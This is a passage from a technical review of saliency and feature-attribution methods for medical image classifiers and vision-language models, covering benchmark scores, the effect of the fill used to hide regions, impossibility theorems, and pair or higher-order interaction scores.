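| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 5.7 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.7 | 9.4 | 13.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |

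The way the boxes were drawn explains these poor scores better than the idea that the network relied on other parts of the image. When the researchers tuned the threshold for each method and model on separate questions, the overall score for integrated gradients doubled from 13.2 to 26.4, slightly above tuned occlusion at 25.8. The measure also rewards very large boxes. Gradient-weighted attention has the highest score in the table on two of the datasets, and its boxes were so large that almost every expert box fit entirely inside them.

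The selection also makes the benchmark favour cases with all the evidence in one place, which should be the easiest ones for a saliency map. For example, if the model judged whether a heart was enlarged by comparing it with the chest, an edit outside the heart's box could change the answer, so the case would tend to be dropped.

Some low scores come from a faulty calculation. *AtomEx* (2026) compared several methods on a vision transformer against the CheXlocalize outlines. For fluid around the lungs, Grad-CAM and three other methods reached overlaps of 0.21 to 0.25, at least two and a half times that of a box in the centre. AttnLRP and integrated gradients scored lower. But AttnLRP's pixel scores added up to only 48 per cent of the output on average, and to 17 per cent for fluid in the lungs. Integrated gradients, with 32 steps from a black image, also missed its required total by a wide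 margin. The paper concludes that little can be learned about the two methods from these low scores. Checking completeness takes little computation and can catch such faults.

### An audit of models that answer in words

In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) ran three tests on medical vision-language models. The first checks whether a map overlaps the radiologists' box more than it overlaps boxes placed elsewhere. The second checks whether the map's score falls inside the CheXlocalize outlines. For the third, they covered each of 256 image patches with grey, recorded how the answer's margin changed, and correlated these changes with the map.

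Every vision-language model whose maps the researchers examined failed at least one test, while two ordinary X-ray classifiers, according to the paper, passed all three. But the researchers didn't use the same maps for both groups. For the vision-language models, they used four methods, mostly based on attention weights, and added integrated gradients and RISE in the covering test. For the classifiers, they used only Grad-CAM. The audit didn't include LRP or DeepLIFT.

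Integrated gradients did badly on three versions of Google's MedGemma. Its scores had a correlation of between −0.21 and −0.28 with the effect of covering a patch, so it tended to give higher scores to patches that mattered less. One model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation between its attention and the covering test, but this is uninteresting because the model gave the same answer without the image 99.1 per cent of the time, so there was hardly any effect to locate.

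The contrast with the classifiers is less sharp than the summary suggests. For the classifiers, the paper reports only the outline test and, for one of the two, a test that reveals the highest-scoring parts of an image first. It gives no classifier figures for the first test or for the correlation with covered patches. On the outlines, one classifier's Grad-CAM map had a mass accuracy of 0.209, and its strongest pixel fell on the finding in 37.5 per cent of cases. MedGemma's best figures were 0.214 and about 51 per cent. A map "passed" if it beat a shuffled comparison, and some of MedGemma's maps did that too. The covering test is stronger evidence against the vision-language models' maps, since the correlation didn't become positive with any of the fills the researchers tried.

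### When the hiding distorts the test

Hiding a region means replacing it with something else, and the network also reacts to the replacement. For instance, a grey patch on the lung beside the heart might make the heart look wider.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how much the choice of fill matters. They trained a vision transformer to classify breast MRI scans as having no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one. Then they hid patches in order of saliency, highest first, and averaged the model's confidence as they went. With a good map, confidence should fall early, so a lower average indicates a better map.

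| Map | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Patch excluded from attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

With black patches, all the maps do about as well as a random order. The "black" value was far darker than anything in the scans, so the model's confidence probably collapsed whichever patches went first. Someone who ran only this version would conclude that Grad-CAM is worthless on this model. Grad-CAM does far better than random in the last column, which uses no fill and leaves the patch out of the transformer's attention calculation. Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking of methods changes with the fill, but the two best methods stay the same and the differences between them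 are within the margin of error. The fill mostly affects whether the test can distinguish a good map from a random one.

They also averaged each method's maps over the three classes, which worsened Grad-CAM's result with excluded patches from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random order. So most of Grad-CAM's advantage came from information about the class, which the converging versions of LRP lose.

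The study is limited because its model was right on only 57 per cent of the test scans and its seven methods did not include integrated gradients, LRP or DeepLIFT.

### What a pathology guideline recommends

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, Innani, You and colleagues (2026) give recommendations for explaining networks that analyze tissue slides, on behalf of a specialist group of the medical imaging society MICCAI. They suggest Grad-CAM, attention maps, LIME or RISE to show where a network focused. They recommend LRP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT to measure how much each part of the image contributed, and ask researchers using these methods to report the propagation rule, the reference image and the number of steps.

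The chest X-ray results give little support to that second recommendation, which rests on the methods' mathematical grounding. The guideline itself treats their maps as showing only association, and it requires a test that alters a region before anyone claims that the region drives the output. It also recommends reporting at least one gradient-based and one perturbation-based method together and describing where they disagree. This comparison would have exposed the problem with the integrated gradients maps in the MedGemma audit.

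Innani and colleagues advise altering image regions by blurring, changing colours or filling in neighbouring tissue, and warn against solid colours. The MRI results also count against black, but the darkest value in each scan, which is a solid colour too, separated good maps from random ones well. The chest X-ray benchmark also favoured a solid fill over realistic editing. MedFocus, a method from the same researchers as the benchmark, hides one anatomical region after another and picks the one with the largest effect. Its boxes overlapped the experts' by 37.9 per cent when it set the region to zero and by 32.3 per cent when it used realistic editing. This is surprising, because the same image editor had selected the test cases. Realistic editing may leave traces of the disease behind, whereas zeros remove everything. No single fill works best in all three settings, so a test needs a random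 order or a random region as a control, whichever fill it uses.

Medical bodies don't agree that a model needs such maps. Innani and colleagues report that 37 experts convened by ESMO, the European cancer specialists' society, considered sound ground truth, performance and generalisability essential for AI-based biomarkers, but considered explainability only a recommendation. Regulators in the United States and Europe haven't specified what evidence about an explanation is enough.

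## Can one score per region describe a combination?

When a saliency map fails a test, a better formula might have passed, but some failures may come from the format itself. A map gives each region one number, and a network may combine regions in a way that no such list of numbers can describe. An interaction is an effect of several regions together that isn't the sum of their separate effects.

### Predicting every removal

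People often use a map to predict what would happen if some regions disappeared. You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, measure how well any list of scores can do this. Suppose region i has the score αᵢ and someone blackens a set S of regions. The scores then predict that the output will fall by the sum of the scores in S. The deletion error is the gap between the actual fall and the predicted one:

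deletion error = |f(x) − f(x without S) − Σ αᵢ over the regions in S|

Insertion error starts from a black image instead. It compares the rise in output when only the regions in S are present with the same sum:

insertion error = |f(only S) − f(black) − Σ αᵢ over the regions in S|

You and colleagues add up each error over all possible sets.

One score per region cannot always predict the effect of removing several regions together. Suppose a model's output is the product of three inputs, f = x₁x₂x₃, where each input represents one region and equals 1. Setting any one, two or all three inputs to 0 by blackening their regions lowers the output from 1 to 0. Each region must therefore have a score of 1 to match the effect of removing it alone, but adding these scores gives a predicted fall of 2 for two regions and 3 for all three.

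| Scores | Error for each single region | Error for each pair | Error for all three | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| ½, ½, ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ | 2 |
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ⅔ | ⅓ | 0 | 3 |

No list of scores has a total error below 2. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both give each region a score of ⅓. Completeness ensures that these scores correctly predict the effect of removing all the regions, but for this function their predictions for every other removal are wrong.

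For a single product, scores of zero describe insertion correctly except for the complete image. Insertion is harder to describe when products overlap. For x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ with each input at 1, the output is 2, and the list of scores with the smallest total insertion error is (0, 1, 0). This list scores the outer two regions zero, although blackening either of them halves the output.

You et al. proved lower bounds on the total deletion error for a product and on the total insertion error for a sum of two overlapping products. They computed these bounds for up to 20 inputs and fitted exponential curves to them, but they only conjectured that the exponential growth continues beyond that. For the product, direct calculation confirms that it does. With an even number n of inputs, the smallest total is C(n, n/2) − 1, where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the inputs. This is 5 for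 four inputs and 184,755 for 20.

These totals are less severe than they seem, because the number of possible sets doubles with every added input. The average error per set falls from 0.31 with four inputs to 0.18 with 20. The fitted curve for overlapping products grows by a factor of only 1.2 per input, so the average error for those products would fall even faster.

Scores for groups of regions remove the error. If the three regions of the product form one group with a score of 1, and the group counts as gone when any member is gone, the score correctly predicts the effect of every removal. You et al. prove that a polynomial with m terms needs at most m groups. To find the groups, they train a model that proposes up to 20, each containing a fifth of the image patches. A pre-trained classifier makes a prediction from each group alone, and the model adds up these predictions with learned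 weights. The resulting scores explain this weighted sum, which can differ from the classifier's prediction for the whole image.

### Three networks with the same score

A developer may have a narrower question, such as whether the output rises or falls when one pixel gets slightly brighter. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method that is both complete and linear can do better than guessing at questions like this. Linear means that if a network adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score that its own function would get alone. Integrated gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

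Three networks with a single input show how this happens. The input is 1, the reference is 0, and the output runs in straight lines between the values given:

| Behaviour near 1 | Output at 0 | at 0.9 | at 1 | at 1.1 | Integrated gradients | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rising | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| flat | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| falling | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −10 |

When a model has only one input, completeness requires that input's score to equal f(1) − f(0), however the output behaves near 1. Changing the output at 0 can therefore produce any score without altering the behaviour near 1. The argument extends to images by linearity, because a network with thousands of inputs may respond to only one of them in this way.

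The theorem is about two hypotheses about the network, for example "flat" and "rising". A user's test has one rate of correct answers when the first is true and another when the second is true. In the worst case over all allowed networks, these rates add up to at most 1, the same total as guessing by coin flip.

The proof assumes that the pixel can vary continuously around its current value and that the reference lies at least partly outside the range of changes in question. A black reference usually meets the second condition, unless the pixel is itself nearly black. The proof also assumes that the class of possible networks is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as ReLU networks of moderate size are. Training may rule out the networks the proof relies on, so the theorem doesn't prove that the map of a particular trained network is uninformative.

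Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested trained networks too, using five tabular datasets and three datasets of small images. They varied one feature by up to 10 per cent of its range and checked whether the scores predicted the effect. Integrated gradients and Shapley values were close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but were also close to random guessing on images. Each feature in the image tests was a single pixel, so the results provide little evidence about whole regions such as a glove or a letter.

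The theorem limits what a user can infer from the scores. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but this is incorrect because integrated gradients satisfies both requirements.

If the model is linear, all of these methods still recover its behaviour. The gradient also reliably describes the effect of sufficiently small changes, as the last column of the table suggests, even though it too gives only one number per input. The problem therefore comes from the family of formulas rather than from using one number per input.

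A user can also skip the map and query the network repeatedly. Suppose the output can't change faster than L times the change in a pixel, and the user wants to detect an effect of size ε when the pixel changes by up to δ. After n random trials, the chance of detecting it is at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials give 92 per cent. If ten pixels can vary independently, the user needs roughly 20,000 trials to reach 90 per cent. Hiding a region with one chosen fill takes a single trial, but the result applies only to that fill.

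### Networks trained on AND, OR and exclusive-or

Schwenke and Atzmueller also compared the methods on each logical rule separately. Explaining a false OR requires all the inputs, while one true input is enough to explain a true OR, the reverse of AND. Their exclusive-or is true when exactly one input is true, so explaining a true result requires all the inputs, but two true inputs are enough to explain a false one.

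They ranked the 14 methods on four properties: how reliably the needed inputs outscored the irrelevant ones, whether the highlighted inputs logically support the accuracy of a network retrained on them, whether information about the class leaks into the scores of other inputs, and whether average scores can serve as weights for predicting the class. The table gives average ranks, where 1 is the best possible. LRP here is the classic version.

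| Rules in the data | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT | LRP | Deconvnet | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 4.5 | 5.9 | 9.1 | 8.1 | integrated gradients |
| OR | 5.1 | 7.8 | 9.1 | 7.4 | LRP-Rollout (3.8) |
| Exclusive-or | 4.8 | 5.4 | 8.1 | 5.3 | feature permutation (3.5) |
| AND and OR | 2.4 | 5.3 | 11.8 | 5.4 | integrated gradients |
| All three | 7.1 | 7.6 | 7.3 | 6.5 | attention weights (3.4) |

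LRP-Rollout combines a transformer's attention weights across layers, and feature permutation replaces an input's value with its values from other examples. Every method struggled with exclusive-or, so a method that ranked well on that rule didn't necessarily produce a good map. Integrated gradients also lost its lead when all three rules occurred together. Schwenke and Atzmueller didn't test images, but they expect integrated gradients to do well on them, since an object is usually a combination of parts (AND) that can each look several ways (OR).

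Their experiments with pairs of inputs are harder to interpret. They averaged the scores over a dataset and used the averages as weights to predict each network's answers, once with a weight for every input value and once with a weight for every pair of values. These are the percentages of answers predicted correctly:

| Method | Weights for single inputs | Weights for pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 50.1 | 63.4 |
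| DeepLIFT | 58.0 | 62.3 |
| LRP | 55.7 | 66.2 |
| Attention weights | 60.0 | 76.5 |
| SHAP-IQ | 52.9 | 60.5 |

Pair scores helped all 14 methods, but for ten of them, including integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and classic LRP, Schwenke and Atzmueller made the pair scores by copying the single scores into a square. Copying adds nothing to the map of any one input, so the improvement has to come from recording which values occur together across the dataset. SHAP-IQ, which does compute interactions for each input, gained less than eight points.

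### Pair scores for a product

Integrated Hessians, a method from Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, measures interactions within a single input. A region's integrated gradients score is itself a function of the image, so one can apply integrated gradients to it again and ask how much region j contributed to the score of region i. For two different regions, the result is

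Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ st · ∂²f(x′ + st(x − x′))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ ds dt

The second derivative in this formula is the rate at which brightening one region changes the slope for the other. For f = x₁x₂ it is 1 everywhere, and the integral of st is ¼. At (3, 1) with a black reference, Γ₁₂ is therefore 3·1·¼ = 0.75. A region's score with itself is whatever remains of its single score, here 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. The sum 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ has the same output at this point and the same single scores:

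| | Product x₁x₂ | Sum 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 3 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Γ₁₁ and Γ₂₂ | 0.75, 0.75 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| Γ₁₂ and Γ₂₁ | 0.75, 0.75 | 0, 0 |

Only the pair scores show that the two patches interact in the product. They also help with exclusive-or, for which integrated gradients returns a blank map whether both patches are dark or both are bright. The pair scores are all zero when both patches are dark, but when both are bright, each patch scores 0.5 with itself and −0.5 with the other. Janizek and colleagues found the same kind of difference in a trained network.

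They interpret Γ₁₁ as the region's main effect, what is left after subtracting its interactions. In the product, half of the output goes to these main effects, although neither patch produces any output alone. Another way to measure the interaction is to take the output with both patches present, subtract the output for each patch alone and add the output with neither patch present. This gives 3 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 3, which assigns the whole output to the pair.

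ReLU networks need an extra step. They consist of straight pieces, so their second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, and Integrated Hessians would find no interactions. Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with a smooth curve, without retraining the network:

SoftPlus(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + exp(βz))

A higher β brings the curve closer to a ReLU. For the two-patch minimum at (3, 1), Γ₁₂ is 0.12 with β = 10 and 0.02 with β = 100, although the output requires both patches. The pair score misses this combination almost as badly as integrated gradients did, because the line from black to the image moves away from the bend where the two patches interact. A smoother curve makes the interaction easier to detect but changes the network more.

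The number of scores is another obstacle, since n regions have n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 4,950 for 100 regions and about 8.4 million for the 4,096 pixels of a TextBox image. In a speed test on 1,000 inputs with 500 features each, Janizek and colleagues estimated that even a rough approximation of Shapley interactions would take about 1,000 hours. Integrated Hessians scales better because graphics processors can compute many second derivatives in parallel, but readers still can't take in thousands of pairs drawn on one picture.

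*Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) extends the method to groups of three or more inputs by applying integrated gradients three or more times. Summing the scores over one index gives the scores of the next lower order. On simulated data with eight inputs, the scores recovered the known pairs and triples. The paper also analyses house prices with six variables, but it does not analyse images.

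Pair scores can fail on three regions much as single scores fail on two. For x₁x₂x₃ with each input at 1, all nine pair scores are 1/9. The function

(4/9)(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃) − (1/9)(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)

contains no three-way product, yet it has the same output and the same nine pair scores. Blackening one region lowers the output to 0 in the first function and to 2/9 in the second. Third-order scores can tell the two apart, but 100 regions have 161,700 triples.

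### Exclusive-or with three inputs

In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (June 2026) proved that pair scores can fail on three inputs in another way. Researchers commonly take a positive pair score to mean that two inputs work together, and a negative one to mean that they are redundant, so either can stand in for the other. The proof uses three-way exclusive-or, which is 1 if an odd number of its three inputs are 1. Random values of 0 or 1 replace any missing inputs.

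If any of the three inputs is missing, the expected output is ½ whatever the values of the others, so the whole effect appears only when all three are present. Some indices, such as Shapley-Taylor, separate effects of different orders and give every pair a score of 0. The Shapley interaction index instead averages a pair's joint effect with the third input missing, which is 0, and with it present, which is ½ or −½. The average is ¼ when the output is 1 and −¼ when it is 0, so the same rule appears cooperative in the first case and redundant in the second.

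Aghilar and colleagues propose three numbers for each input. They measure how much adding the input reduces the prediction error, starting from every possible set of other inputs. The unique effect is the smallest reduction. The redundant effect is the reduction the input achieves alone, minus the smallest. The joint effect is the largest reduction minus the one the input achieves alone. The table applies these definitions with all inputs of AND and OR at 1, and with black instead of random values for their missing inputs:

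| Rule | Shapley value of each input | Pair score | Unique, redundant, joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND of two inputs | ½ | 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| OR of two inputs | ½ | −1 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Three-way exclusive-or, output 1 | ⅙ | 0 or ¼ | 0, 0, ½ |
| Three-way exclusive-or, output 0 | −⅙ | 0 or −¼ | 0, 0, ½ |

Unlike single scores, pair scores can distinguish AND from OR here. Only the three-number profile is right in every row, but it doesn't show which regions act together, so a user would need further scores to learn that.

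The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Aghilar and colleagues say in a remark that it covers this example and is not a universal impossibility result. The problem arises when the entire effect requires three or more inputs. A score for the triple as a whole would also show the effect, with a value of ½ or −½.

Computing the profile exactly requires a prediction for each of the 2ⁿ possible sets of inputs. Aghilar and colleagues therefore sample the sets, which can make the unique effect look larger than it is. On simulated data with eight inputs, their estimates had a correlation of 0.98 with the true unique effects and 0.91 with the true joint effects of pairs. They also tried the method on 880 chest X-rays with boxes around the findings, divided into 196 patches:

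| Map | Strongest pixel in the box | Output while removing regions (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.433 | 0.315 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.335 | 0.294 |
| The three-number method | 0.286 | 0.269 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.268 | 0.332 |
| Random | 0.030 | 0.309 |

The paper emphasises the comparison with Grad-CAM, which was worse than a random map in the removal test. The new method did best in that test, but the plain gradient was far better at pointing to the finding. Neither column measures whether the method correctly separates unique, redundant and joint effects on X-rays, because nobody knows their true values.

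### One score for one stated question

These results still allow a list of scores that answers a single question. For the three-way product, the scores (1, 1, 1) exactly predict the effect of removing any one region. They add up to three times the output, but this doesn't matter if the developer only wants to know what would happen without one particular region. She can compute the scores with one extra prediction per region.

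Sarpong and Commey defend single scores in a similar way. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), integrated gradients gives (½, ½) with the reference (0, 0) and (0, 1) with the reference (1, 0). They consider both answers valid, because the first divides the effect of lighting both patches and the second gives the effect of lighting the second patch when the first is already lit. Relatedly, Bilodeau and colleagues conclude from their theorem that users should define the task first and then look for a method that addresses it directly.

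A score is useful only if the stated question is the one the developer cares about. If either of two regions is enough for the answer, as with fluid on both sides of the chest, removing one at a time correctly gives each a score of 0, although together they matter. In the baseball example, the developer might use such scores to see how the network performs without the hitter or without the glove. To test for the case of the bat against the garage wall, where both are missing, she would have to remove both at once.
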